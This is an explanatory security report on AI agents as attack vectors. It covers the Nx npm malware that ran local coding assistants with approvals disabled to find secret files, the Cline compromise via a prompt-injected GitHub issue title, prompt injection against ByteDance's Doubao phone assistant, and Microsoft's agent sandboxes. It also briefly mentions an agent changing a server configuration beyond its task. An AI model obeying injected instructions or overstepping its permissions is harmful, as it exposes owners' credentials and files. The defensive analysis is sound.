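Nx's developers keep their code on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes by opening a pull request. On 21 August the team added an automated job to check the title of each pull request. The job inserted the title into a shell command, so it would run commands that a stranger put in the title. The job also had permission to change the project's files.

Someone pointed out the flaw on X that night, and the team removed the job from the main version of the code the next day. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), which reproduces the team's advisory, explains that older branches still contained the job. On 24 August an attacker apparently opened a pull request against one of these branches. The command in the pull request's title started the team's publishing job with an altered script, which sent the attacker the token for publishing Nx on the npm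 registry.

The first malicious version appeared on npm at 6:32 pm Eastern time on 26 August, and seven more versions of the main package followed in about two hours. npm removed them at 10:44 pm. Strumpflohner says they were available for four hours, while Kurmi says just over five. Unlike genuine releases, the malicious versions had no signed record of where the team had built them, but npm installs packages without one.

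The attackers put their malware in a script that runs as soon as someone installs the package. Some victims didn't use Nx but had the Nx Console extension in their code editor. The extension downloaded the latest Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware. The advisory also lists AI agents among the programs that may install a package without the owner's knowledge.

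### What the malware did with the assistants

The malware worked only on Linux and macOS, according to *s1ngularity* (2025), the security company Wiz's first report on the attack. Ordinary code collected GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords. The malware then checked for three command-line assistants: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q.

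If the malware found an installed AI assistant, it started the assistant with an option that turns off approval prompts. It then gave the assistant a written request to search the disk for certain kinds of files and save a list of their locations. The malware used this list to choose files to upload. Some versions of the request included an instruction not to open the files, which may have made the task look harmless.

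The malware created a public repository with "s1ngularity-repository" in its name in the victim's GitHub account, and published everything it collected there. It encoded the data twice, but anyone who found the repository could decode it without a password. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attackers used GitHub to avoid setting up servers that might identify them. The malware also added a shutdown command to files that run whenever the victim opens a terminal.

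### How much the attackers stole

The two most detailed counts come from Wiz and GitGuardian (2025). GitGuardian searches GitHub for leaked secrets, the security industry's term for passwords and keys.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First leak | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories with at least one secret |
| Secrets in the first leak | Over 2,000, verified | 2,349, about half still valid |
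| Files leaked through the assistants' searches | Over 20,000, from 225 users in a sample | No count |
| Private repositories later made public | Over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Secrets in those repositories | Thousands of valid ones | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |

The first two rows differ partly because GitGuardian counted repositories created within about 15 hours, while Wiz counted people. Wiz reports its private repository figures as minimums. Neither company could count people who ran the malware but had no GitHub login for it to use. Those people's secrets may have stayed on their own disks.

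The private repositories became public because the stolen GitHub tokens still worked. GitHub quickly deleted the first set of leaked repositories, but almost 90% of the tokens in them were still valid more than 24 hours later, according to Wiz. On 28 August the attackers began using these tokens to publish their victims' private code. GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk, and by the evening of 30 August only about 5% still worked.

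### How often the assistants complied

The assistants often failed to follow the malware's instructions. GitGuardian found 366 infected systems on which the malware had targeted an assistant, and only 95 of them (26%) produced the list of files. GitGuardian suggests that many assistants refused, and some replied that they wouldn't run what looked like a search for passwords.

Refusals seem to explain only part of the failures. Wiz found that Claude refused in almost a quarter of interactions. Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Other runs failed because the owner's account had no credit left or the assistant wasn't logged in. Claude's option for skipping approvals sometimes required approval itself. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini's default settings kept it inside its working folder, whether or not the model recognised an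 attack.

Many of the searches that ran covered only the folder where Nx was installed, so the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files belonging to Nx. Wiz concludes that the assistants helped steal data in under a quarter of cases, but doesn't specify whether those cases include victims without an assistant. If they do, the success rate among victims with an assistant could be nearly twice as high, because about half of the victims in Wiz's sample had one. GitGuardian found an assistant on only 33% of the systems it examined.

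The attackers also changed the request during the attack. An early version listed the names and locations of cryptocurrency wallets and key files. In a later one, they claimed that the assistant was carrying out an authorised penetration test, a simulated break-in that a system's owner has agreed to. Wiz links that wording to refusals, so a claim that might reassure a person apparently made the models more likely to refuse. Another version described an ordinary search for settings files.

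### Whether the malware needed an assistant

The assistants added little to the danger in the Nx attack. The malware ran in the owner's account with the owner's authority, so it could have read the files without them. Ordinary code stole nearly everything of value. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the assistants helped to find, compared with more than 2,000 in the leak as a whole.

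An assistant might still save the attacker from having to write and test code for each kind of file and each operating system. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* presents the use of local assistants as a new way for malware to discover files. But the early Nx request already listed the file names to look for, and a programmer with such a list needs only a few more lines of code to search a disk for them.

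The Nx malware didn't use the assistant's ability to read documents, which would have made the assistant more useful to the attackers. A script can find every PDF in a folder, but it would have trouble picking out the contract whose disclosure would hurt the owner most. An assistant could read them all and choose.

*NX Breach*, by the security company Deepwatch, argues that malware with an AI model will act more like a human intruder, who tries something else when one method fails. This is plausible for an agent that keeps working toward a goal, but the Nx malware gave each assistant one request and depended on the result. Wiz says AI makes malware more flexible but less consistent, because more things have to be in place for it to work. The failures in August 2025 fit Wiz's description better than Deepwatch's. They involved models that are now more than a year old, so today's assistants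 could be more useful to an attacker or more likely to refuse.

Another argument for the attackers' method is that security software expects an assistant to read many files. On a programmer's computer, an alarm for every such search would go off all day. Wiz suggests that AI might also help malware avoid detection by making it more flexible and less familiar, but gives no evidence that either effect helped in the Nx attack. However, package installers rarely launch an assistant with approvals turned off, so security software could watch for that. The request also went to the model's provider, which had a chance to refuse it.

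Most of the more than 50 large organisations that Wiz contacted had not known that the attack affected them. Wiz says this was because the leaked data often appeared in employees' own GitHub accounts, outside the organisation's logs. The data would have appeared there even if the malware had not used AI assistants.

### Permissions that an agent can pass on

The objection is weakest if the agent can open something that the malware can't. This can happen on a Mac even when both run in the same person's account, because a program needs the owner's permission to open the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folders. A broader permission, Full Disk Access, also covers data such as emails, messages and Safari's browsing history.

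macOS normally gives these permissions to an application and extends them to the programs that the application starts. Suppose an owner gives the Terminal application Full Disk Access because her coding assistant keeps asking to open files. Every command she runs in Terminal can now read her messages as well. If one of those commands installs a poisoned package, the malware gets the same access, and macOS shows no further request.

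GitGuardian found that 85% of the systems infected in the Nx attack ran macOS, but the attackers probably gained little from the permissions the AI assistant inherited. The malware started the assistant itself, so the assistant would normally have inherited only the permissions the malware already had. The malware also mostly targeted tokens, SSH keys and settings files, which programmers usually keep outside the folders that macOS protects.

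Malware is more dangerous when an agent starts it. If the owner has given the agent's own application Full Disk Access and the agent installs a poisoned package, the package's script can inherit that access. Malware can also send instructions to an agent that is already running with broader permissions. With OpenClaw, it would need the gateway's token, which it could probably read from the owner's files. The agent could then open and return the contents of the owner's messages, which macOS would have stopped the malware from opening directly.

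Ordinary desktop programs on Windows and Linux mostly don't have separate permissions of this kind. Malware in the owner's account can usually read the same files as her agent, unless the agent runs as an administrator or in another account. On those systems, any extra access the agent has is more likely to be to online services, which malware can often reach by copying the agent's keys.

### Stealing an agent's settings and keys

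An infostealer can take those keys without starting the agent, because agents such as OpenClaw keep them in files on the disk. According to GitGuardian, the Nx attackers also targeted the settings and login tokens of Claude, Gemini and Q. Most of the valid secrets that Wiz found in the files from the assistants' searches were for AI services and cloud platforms.

Many agents' settings contain more than one secret, because the instructions for MCP servers often call for putting passwords and keys directly in the settings file. In a 2026 study of these files, GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct exposed secrets, which shows how common the practice is, though the figure is not a count of thefts. A criminal who steals one file may get the keys to the owner's email, calendar and company database.

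A thief who steals a key for an AI service can run up the owner's bill. A stolen mail token can give the thief access to the mailbox from another computer, possibly for months after the owner has removed the malware. The thief could also use notes in an agent's memory files about the owner's family, employer and habits to create a convincing scam.

The objection has less force here. The settings file is there because the owner installed an agent that has to work while she is away. If she had kept logging in to each service by hand, there might have been no long-lasting token to steal. Still, malware can copy a settings file without a model's help, and infostealers took passwords and browser sessions long before agents existed.

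### The Cline compromise

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorized release of Cline, a coding agent. Apart from the version number, the only change was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw. The release stayed up for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

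The break-in began with a different agent, Claude, which Cline's developers had set up in December 2025 to read and sort problem reports on the project's GitHub page. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could open a report, and Claude could run shell commands while handling it. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

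In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed how to exploit it with a report title that told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. In a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every test, although Khan doesn't say how many tests he ran. The package's installation script ran immediately, so the model couldn't inspect the code first.

The sorting job couldn't publish Cline, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that built the nightly release. An attacker could fill this store with more than 10 GB of junk to make GitHub delete the genuine files, then add malicious ones under the same names. The nightly job would load them and expose its publishing tokens. According to Khan, these tokens also worked for Cline's normal releases, including its code-editor extension, which had millions of installations.

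Nx and Cline both let a title written by a stranger control an automated job. Nx's developers could fix their mistake reliably by making the shell treat the title as plain text. No equally reliable fix exists for a language model, so Cline's developers had to remove the agent's access, which they did by deleting the sorting job.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the project's maintainers, but they acted only when he published it on 9 February. They then deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. By that time someone had already attacked the project. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traces the break-in to a report that an unknown person opened on 27 January, apparently using a method copied from Khan's public test project. Bargury thinks this person was a bug hunter making a point, because the false release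 contained no malware.

Sources disagree about how much danger the release created. Likhith warns that OpenClaw gives an attacker a lasting foothold, because its gateway keeps running in the background and restarts after a reboot. But Endor Labs, another security company, found that the false release neither installed nor started the gateway service. Endor Labs judged the impact low because victims had OpenClaw's files but no working agent.

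A more determined attacker could have used the same script to set up and start the gateway. OpenClaw would then have worked as remote-control software. Antivirus programs would have been unlikely to block it, because it is a legitimate program that many people install on purpose. Criminals already misuse remote-support tools in this way. Updating Cline doesn't remove OpenClaw, so anyone who installed the false release has to uninstall it separately.

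## ByteDance's Doubao assistant and system-wide control of a phone

An infostealer running in someone's account on a Windows PC can read most of what that person can, but an ordinary phone app can't, because phone operating systems isolate apps from one another. An assistant that orders a taxi in one app and messages a friend about it in another needs an exception to that isolation. In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched a phone with such an exception for its Doubao assistant. Within days, several of China's biggest apps were blocking it.

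### How phones keep apps apart

Android gives each app its own user ID. The kernel checks that ID when an app tries to open a file, so a game can't read a chat app's stored messages. iOS isolates apps in a similar way. Apps can share a photo or a link through channels that both support, but they can't normally read another app's screen or press its buttons.

Most people also get their apps from a store, which can check them beforehand and remove bad ones later. Stores miss some malware, and Android owners can install apps from elsewhere, but the sandbox still applies to those apps. Android and iOS also restrict what an app can do when it is off screen, partly to save the battery, so an ordinary app can't easily run all day the way OpenClaw's gateway does on a Mac mini.

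A security specialist quoted under a pseudonym in 聯合新聞網's *陸AI系統級控制權開打 騰訊、阿里禁豆包AI手機登錄* says that an assistant that works across apps needs extra permissions because the sandbox stops one app from reaching another's data.

### The first Doubao phone

ZTE's Nubia M153 went on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan ($495), to developers and industry professionals only. ZTE gave Doubao INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that manufacturers usually reserve for their own system components, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. A program with this permission can send touches to any app on the phone. Apps from a store can't get the permission, even if the phone's owner wants to grant it. Doubao could also read the screen, which requires separate permissions on Android.

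The assistant took a screenshot, worked out where to tap, sent the tap and checked the result. It could make bookings, place orders, track parcels across several shopping apps and reply to messages. A task could run in the background while the owner used another app. If the owner asked for a milk tea, the assistant found the shop, filled the basket and left the payment to the owner.

The next day, WeChat began logging some users out after Doubao had operated the app, and on 3 December ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, according to 深蓝财经's *突发！豆包想操纵手机* (2026). WeChat denied taking any special action and suggested that users might have triggered its existing risk controls. This is plausible because such controls are designed to detect behavior that doesn't resemble a person's.

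Other apps went further. 聯合新聞網 reports that Taobao and several other Alibaba apps refused logins on the phone even when the owner opened them by hand. The apps of two large banks told users to turn the assistant off before continuing. The game *Honor of Kings* detected the assistant and allowed only manual play.

ByteDance replied that the assistant needed the owner's authorisation for its high-risk permission, did not store screen content, and could be interrupted at any time, according to DoNews's *豆包手机助手* (2026), a page of news summaries about the assistant. On 5 December, ByteDance nevertheless restricted the assistant in financial apps, some games, and apps that pay users small rewards for activity.

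The owner's authorisation was not enough because the app developers had not agreed to the assistant's access. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist quoted in SMU's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall*, was surprised that ZTE had granted system-level access without their consent. He also asked who would be accountable if the assistant made a mistake while doing something the user had not explicitly approved.

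In February 2026 someone claimed that the Doubao assistant had a security flaw. According to DoNews, ByteDance called the claim a smear that exaggerated the risk, and said it had received no proper vulnerability report but had strengthened its protections. The dispute does not establish how serious any flaw was.

### Banking malware and accessibility services

Banks had reason to distrust simulated taps long before Doubao. Android lets an app register as an accessibility service, which can read on-screen text aloud or press buttons for someone who can't use a touchscreen. Such a service has to see and operate other apps, so Android requires the owner to turn it on in the settings.

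Criminals have abused accessibility services for years. A typical banking trojan is disguised as a parcel tracker or video player and shows the owner instructions to turn on its accessibility service to finish the installation. Once the owner does, the trojan can tap "Allow" on its own permission requests, copy passwords as the owner types them and read one-time login codes. Some trojans, such as SharkBot, discovered in 2021, could fill in a transfer inside the victim's own banking app, so the bank received a payment from the right phone and account.

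Google responded in Android 13 by making it harder to turn on accessibility services for apps installed from outside an app store. The phone's owner can still lift the restriction, and some malware avoids it by imitating the way a store installs apps. Banking apps also check whether a suspicious accessibility service or a screen-sharing session is running.

OhmyNews' *국가 표준 신원코드, 휴대폰 출고 단계부터 심는다* (2026), a Korean commentary on China's rules for agents, likens an agent's ability to operate the screen to the tools used in remote-control financial fraud. The comparison is fair for the mechanism, because a bank can't easily tell whether a tap from software is making a payment the owner wants or stealing from her account.

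An attacker using a trojan has to persuade the owner to turn on a dangerous setting to get this level of access, but an agent phone comes with it built in. Prompt injection may not require any malware on the phone, because the agent reads messages, product pages and notifications that strangers can write.

Suppose a phone owner asks her assistant to find the cheapest birthday cake delivery. One shop's description includes a line telling assistants to confirm the address by copying the latest text message into the order notes. If that message contains a login code and the assistant complies, the shop receives the code. The sandbox still prevents the shopping app from opening her messages, but the assistant has carried the code from one app to the other.

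A malicious app could use the same method from inside its sandbox. It only has to show text on its own page or in a notification and wait for the assistant to read it. While the assistant is working, the isolation between apps therefore depends on how the model responds to such text.

### ByteDance asks apps for consent

ByteDance launched a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, with phone control as a beta feature. It also introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers declare whether Doubao may operate their apps, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). The first phone with this version, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later.

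For the first 30 days, Doubao would operate only apps whose developers had explicitly agreed to it. After that, ByteDance would gradually add other apps according to their level of risk, except those whose developers had refused. National Business Daily's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) describes a reporter's test on the first day of sales, in which the assistant could open WeChat, Meituan and Taobao but couldn't post, order food or shop inside them.

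Developers can also set narrower limits, such as forbidding the assistant to read sensitive pages, simulate typing, change settings, or publish and delete things, according to 萬's *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*. Most of the big companies instead refused access outright. When the 30 days ended on 14 October, the list of refusals had 151 apps by one count and 155 by another, with well over half from Tencent and Alibaba. Owners can still use all of these apps by hand.

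Security only partly explains the refusals. A shopping site earns money from advertisements and search rankings, and an assistant that picks the product makes both less valuable. ByteDance also competes with many of the companies that refused, including the makers of the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. The banks and phone carriers on the list have less commercial reason to refuse, so their refusals are better evidence of worries about accounts and liability.

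On 21 October ByteDance itself stopped the assistant from operating banking, payment, credit and other financial apps, whether or not the developer had refused. 联合早报's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* cites analysts who point out that the assistant may see verification codes and notifications, and that a mistaken transfer can be hard to reverse. By then the refusal list had grown to 166 entries. The additions included the ride-hailing company Didi and Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026).

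A refusal list, like the file permissions in Microsoft's agent workspace, gives firm protection only if software outside the model enforces it. Even then, it doesn't cover apps that aren't on the list, and a verification code may appear in a notification while the assistant is using one of them.

On 6 November, China's industry ministry issued a notice covering phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent installed. Manufacturers must test the agent and assess its potential for fraud before the device can get a network licence. They must also submit plans for agent updates to the ministry, and can offer the updated service only after an expert review. App stores must have developers declare by electronic signature whether agents may call their apps. Without the developer's consent, an agent may not force access to an app, according to ITHome.

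This appears to reverse ByteDance's default. Under SAEP, Doubao may eventually operate an app if its developer stays silent, whereas under the notice silence would count as refusal. The effect depends on whether the ministry treats simulated taps as "calling" an app, which is how OhmyNews reads the rule. The government isn't trying to stop agent phones. It had already approved the NaviX Ultra in August and four more models, three from Honor, in late September, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access*.

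### Tapping the screen or calling a function

Doubao mainly operates apps as a person would, by looking at the screen and tapping. Apps can instead offer functions that an agent can call, such as "order a taxi" with a pickup point and a destination. Alibaba's Qwen assistant works this way with Alibaba services, including Taobao and the payment app Alipay, and keeps a full log of its actions. The STEPX Neo, one of the phones approved in September, relies on agreements with nearly a hundred companies, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」*. WeChat is also working with phone makers such as Honor to let their assistants use some of its features.

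ByteDance chose to have Doubao tap the screen because tapping works with almost any app without the developer's help. But the same permission lets the assistant press any button on the screen, including "Pay" and "Delete account". It has to identify these buttons from a picture that the app, or someone posting in the app, controls, so a fake button can mislead it.

An app's developer decides what an agent can do through the app's functions. If a bank offers a function to show the balance but none to transfer money, a hijacked agent can't make a transfer through that interface. The app can also detect that an agent is calling, so it can apply a spending limit or ask the owner to confirm. Functions don't stop prompt injection, though. A function that returns the owner's messages also returns whatever strangers have written in them, and an agent may then misuse another function that it is allowed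 to call. A malicious app could also give its function a misleading description, much as malicious skills do on ClawHub.

Google supports both designs. AppFunctions, introduced with Android 16, lets developers list functions for agents. An agent can call them only with a permission that Android reserves for privileged system software, so an ordinary app can't ask the owner for it. The function runs inside the app that offers it, with that app's permissions, and can finish without opening the app on the screen. The developer has to decide which functions need confirmation.

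In February 2026 Google also announced a preview in which its Gemini assistant operates the screen of selected apps, at first for food delivery, groceries and taxis. Gemini works in a separate window in the background while the owner uses the phone. The owner can watch or take over, and Google designed Gemini to alert the owner before it completes a purchase. Restricting Gemini to selected apps is a firmer limit than the alert, because the alert, like Copilot's approval requests, may depend on the model's judgment.

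Apple's main system for automating apps is App Intents, which lets developers offer actions to Siri and Shortcuts, the iPhone's automation app. A developer can make an action ask for confirmation, require an unlocked phone, or open the app so the owner sees what happens. Actions that run in the background have to finish quickly. iOS has no permission that would let an app from the store send taps to other apps, so a third-party developer can't build an assistant that controls the whole iPhone the way Doubao controls a phone. An owner can still schedule a shortcut to run without asking for confirmation each time, provided its actions allow it.

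An agent can call an app's functions only if the company behind the app cooperates, and many companies have reasons not to. Agents then get access in other ways, some of which are riskier. OhmyNews describes Pickle, an agent popular in South Korea, which takes its users' names and passwords for shopping and government sites. A stolen password is more useful to a criminal than permission to call one function, and Pickle's servers hold passwords for many people.

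### Attacks on phone agents and the Aura design

Research on attacking phone agents is less developed than research on coding agents. *ActReal* (2026), a paper on detecting automated use of phones, describes an analysis of nine mobile agents. Researchers looked for weaknesses in how the agents reason, interact with the screen and carry out actions on the system. They found eleven classes of attack surface, or kinds of opening an attacker could try. This count does not measure how often an attack would succeed or how many kinds of attack would work on any one agent.

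The same paper describes a security analysis of Doubao by Zou and colleagues, who propose a different design called Aura. Aura divides the assistant into a System Agent and a set of App Agents, each in its own sandbox, and an Agent Kernel helps enforce fine-grained permissions. The design is meant to restore some of the separation between apps that is lost when a single assistant can access the whole screen.

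In the birthday cake example, the System Agent would give the search to the shopping app's agent, which would read the hostile product description but have no access to the messages. To get the login code, it would need help from the messaging app's agent. The Agent Kernel could block that request because finding a cake doesn't require reading messages, and the attack would then fail even though the text had misled one of the models.

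The protection would be weaker if the task needed both apps. For example, an owner might ask the assistant to order the cake that her sister recommended in a message. The messaging agent would legitimately need to pass on text, and the permission check would have to distinguish the recommendation from a login code. The System Agent is also a weak point because it has to read the App Agents' results to plan the next step, and an attacker could hide instructions in those results.

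*AOHP* (2026) describes a version of Android rebuilt for agents, which can hide sensitive data before the agent sees it and track where the data goes. In the cake example, it could replace the login code with a placeholder. A case study showed that the system can redact and track data this way, but didn't test it against determined attackers. AOHP also relies on accurate labels for what each app's functions do, and on approval requests that owners can understand and that don't constantly interrupt them. For existing apps, someone would have to supply those labels, or software would have to infer them.

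## Microsoft Execution Containers and other sandboxes for local agents

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a set of sandboxes for AI agents. A sandbox limits which files, websites and other programs a piece of software may use, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits. This is a cruder approach than that of AOHP, the version of Android rebuilt for agents, but it doesn't require any understanding of the data. AOHP can protect a login code only if something has correctly labelled it as one.

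### Limits outside the agent

A developer can have the operating system stop an agent from changing a server's settings. When a command tries to write to the settings file, the system checks only whether that program may write there. The block therefore works even if a hostile page gets the model to ignore an instruction not to change the settings.

The same check also helps when nobody has attacked the agent. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of the general release, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent may need to read the live server's configuration, and might then decide that changing it is the quickest way to finish, which could break the site. A container that allows only reading blocks the change.

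A sandbox works only if the agent can't change its own limits. The one-click attack on OpenClaw could turn off the sandbox because the gateway controlled the sandbox's settings. MXC keeps the policy outside the code it confines, so the code can't give itself more access.

Containment doesn't make the model harder to deceive. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a photo-sorting task in which the agent's commands can change files in the Pictures folder but can't use the network. Hidden text in a photo could still lead the agent to delete all the photos, but its commands couldn't upload them.

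### From the June preview to the October release

Microsoft introduced MXC on 2 June 2026 at Build, its developer conference. In *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), the company promised an early preview of process and session containers, with Linux containers and micro virtual machines to follow. Microsoft also published the code, and Holmwood found ten isolation methods in it (*MXC Internals*, 2026). Six were experimental and one was an empty placeholder. In the project's notes, Microsoft warned users not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet.

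MXC became generally available on 7 October, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. On the same day, GitHub (2026) released an MXC-based sandbox for GitHub Copilot, a coding agent separate from the Copilot assistant in Windows. Codex, OpenClaw and several other programs also support MXC, while support in Claude Code and Perplexity is still to come. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft postponed the features for distinguishing an agent's activity from an employee's and for managing policies centrally. Those features matter mainly to companies.

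Home users get MXC by using a program whose developer has built it in. They can't turn it on in the Windows settings or install it from the Microsoft Store.

General availability doesn't show how well the containers resist attack. In a demonstration in Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, MXC limits the commands of an agent called Sai to one folder and blocks writes outside it. This shows that the rule works on ordinary commands, but malware written to escape would be a harder test.

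### Process containers

A process container is the lightest of MXC's four types. It runs a command in the owner's Windows session but removes most of the access the command would normally inherit. On Windows it uses AppContainer, an existing feature that starts a program with almost no permissions and lets the developer add specific ones.

Holmwood found that MXC creates the program in a suspended state and applies the restrictions before any code can run. MXC also gives the program fresh environment variables. This would keep it from inheriting any passwords in the owner's variables, which the Nx malware collected.

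In the June code, MXC's method of restricting file access depended on the version of Windows. The crudest method changed the access lists on the owner's actual files and had to change them back. If a crash interrupted this, MXC removed the leftover permissions the next time it started.

The container starts quickly and uses few resources, so it suits a coding agent that runs many short commands. Microsoft warns that the container's limits may be too tight for work that involves many long-running programs or needs its own desktop. The contained program shares the Windows kernel with everything else on the PC, so malware that exploits a kernel flaw could escape the container.

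### Session containers

A session container works much like the agent workspace. The agent has its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard, which suits long jobs and agents that operate programs by clicking. The agent can use one of the owner's personal folders only if the developer has shared that folder.

Sharing a folder also shares everything inside it. In June, MXC's developers added an emergency filter that ignored requests to share a whole drive or the main Windows folders. In code comments, they listed other ways of writing the same locations that the filter would miss, and said the problem needed a proper fix in Windows itself.

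Session containers use more resources than process containers because Windows has to run a second session under a separate account alongside the owner's. They also need a slightly newer update of Windows 11. The owner's logins stay in her own account, so the agent can't simply open her browser and use her mail. Like a process container, the session shares the Windows kernel with the rest of the PC.

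### Linux containers

Many programming tools work best on Linux, which Windows can run through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). MXC can place an agent's Linux tools in a WSL container, where they can access only the Windows folders that the policy makes available. Each folder can be read-only or writable.

A virtual machine separates the container from Windows. Each Windows application that uses WSL containers gets its own virtual machine, according to Windows Latest's *I built a Linux container on Windows 11 without Docker Desktop* (2026). Docker Desktop, a popular alternative, runs all its containers in one shared virtual machine, which uses fewer resources but isolates applications from one another less strongly. WSL containers need a processor with virtualization turned on, and they are unsuitable for agents that have to operate Windows programs.

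A container starts from an image, a package of software that somebody else may have built, so a malicious image is another way to get malware into the container. Companies can restrict developers to images from approved sources (Help Net Security, *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*, 2026), but they do so through Intune, Microsoft's device management product, which few home users have.

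### Micro virtual machines

A micro virtual machine runs code on its own small operating system. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates this system from Windows with the processor's help. Malware inside can attack the small system's kernel, but to escape to Windows it would also have to find a flaw in the hypervisor, which normally offers far fewer functions to attack than Windows does. Microsoft's stated reason for this option is that AI models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes.

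The extra protection takes little time and memory by the standards of virtual machines. According to MXC's documentation, one version, Nanvix, takes about 100 milliseconds to start running code and uses about 100 MB of memory. Nanvix copies the permitted folders into the virtual machine and copies the changed files back when the program finishes normally. Malware inside the virtual machine never accesses the original files directly, but a file it has altered can still be copied back to the owner's folder.

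Microsoft recommends micro virtual machines for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code. They are still experimental and too minimal to run the ordinary Windows programs that an office agent might need.

### Writing and testing a policy

A policy is a settings file that lists which folders a program may change, which it may only read and which it may not open. It also controls access to the network, the clipboard and other windows. In the June code, a program could not use the network or clipboard unless the developer allowed it.

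Suppose an owner keeps her shop's website in one folder and asks an agent to add a page. A suitable policy might look like this:

| Resource | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Website folder | Read and change | The agent edits the site here |
| Automatic scripts and agent settings in that folder | Read only | Other programs may run or load them outside the container |
| Copy of the server configuration | Read only | The agent has to see how the site runs |
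| Programming tools | Read and run | The agent builds and tests the site |
| Documents, browser data and login keys | None | The task doesn't need them |
| Network | A package registry and a programming forum | The agent downloads components and looks up errors |
| Clipboard and other windows | None | The owner may have just copied a password |

The row for scripts follows a rule in Codex, which normally lets the agent edit a project but not its Git hooks. These are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, so if the agent could change one, the agent's code would run outside the sandbox the next time the owner used Git. If the whole agent runs in the container, not just its commands, the policy also has to allow a connection to the model provider.

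The first version of a policy often blocks something the agent needs, such as a library in an unexpected folder. MXC has three modes to help with this, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. Enforcement mode blocks everything the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode blocks the same things but records each refused attempt in a report, so the developer can see what the policy is missing. Permissive mode also records the attempts but lets them go ahead unless another protection on the computer blocks them. The reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

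Permissive mode lets a long job finish without interruptions, but the policy provides no protection while this mode is on, so developers should use it only with harmless files and trusted web pages. They should also read the reports from either mode carefully. If the agent comes across a hostile page during a test, the report will list the attacker's requests among the agent's own, and a developer who approves the whole list will change the policy to allow the attack.

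Users of the GitHub Copilot app don't have to write a settings file. They choose the permitted and forbidden folders for each project, decide whether the agent may use the internet and the local network, and control its access to their GitHub logins (GitHub, 2026). GitHub doesn't mention a list of permitted websites among these settings, so a user whose agent needs only one site may have to allow the whole internet.

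### One attack against four setups

Suppose the agent looks up an error on the programming forum. A hostile comment there contains instructions to download a "repair tool" from another site and run it, and the agent follows them. The tool is an infostealer that looks for login keys.

The table compares four setups. In the three with a sandbox, the agent does all its work inside the sandbox, under the same file rules as in the website policy. The network allowlist, which names the only sites the agent may contact, includes the forum but not the attacker's servers. The micro virtual machine has unrestricted internet access. The outcomes are inferred from the rules, assuming that the sandbox has no flaws.

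| Step | No sandbox | File policy only | File policy and network allowlist | Micro virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the hostile page | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, because the forum is allowed | Succeeds |
| Download the infostealer | Succeeds | Succeeds | **Fails** | Succeeds |
| Run it | Succeeds with the owner's rights | Succeeds inside the container | **Fails**, because there is no file to run | Succeeds inside the virtual machine |
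| Steal the owner's login keys | Succeeds | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** |
| Connect to the attacker | Succeeds | Succeeds, without the keys | **Fails** | Succeeds, without the keys |

The file policy protects the login keys, but the infostealer still runs. It can damage the website or steal any passwords in the website folder. If the policy allows it to reach the local network, it can also attack other devices in the house.

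The allowlist stops the attack earlier by blocking the download, but the attacker has ways around this. The comment could contain the malware's code as text for the agent to save and run, or the attacker could publish the infostealer on the permitted package registry. The program would then run, but the file policy would still protect the keys, and the allowlist would block the connection to the attacker's server.

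The micro virtual machine stops no more steps than the file policy does, but the malware would have a harder time breaking out of it. An owner who wants both kinds of protection needs a virtual machine with an allowlist.

Codex's standard settings for a programming project block commands from using the network but let them read most of the files that the owner can, because programming tools need libraries from all over the disk. An infostealer already in the project could read the owner's keys but couldn't send them anywhere. If the owner then turned on unrestricted internet access to download a missing component, the infostealer could send the keys out.

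An allowlist also has to work against programs that try to bypass it. In the June preview, some MXC containers filtered websites through a proxy, an intermediary that programs were asked but not required to use, so malware could connect directly. Microsoft's feature list for the preview marked filtering by site as not yet supported on Windows. The October announcement lists network destinations among the things a policy can limit, but a developer should still check that a direct connection to a forbidden site fails.

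### Harm within the permitted limits

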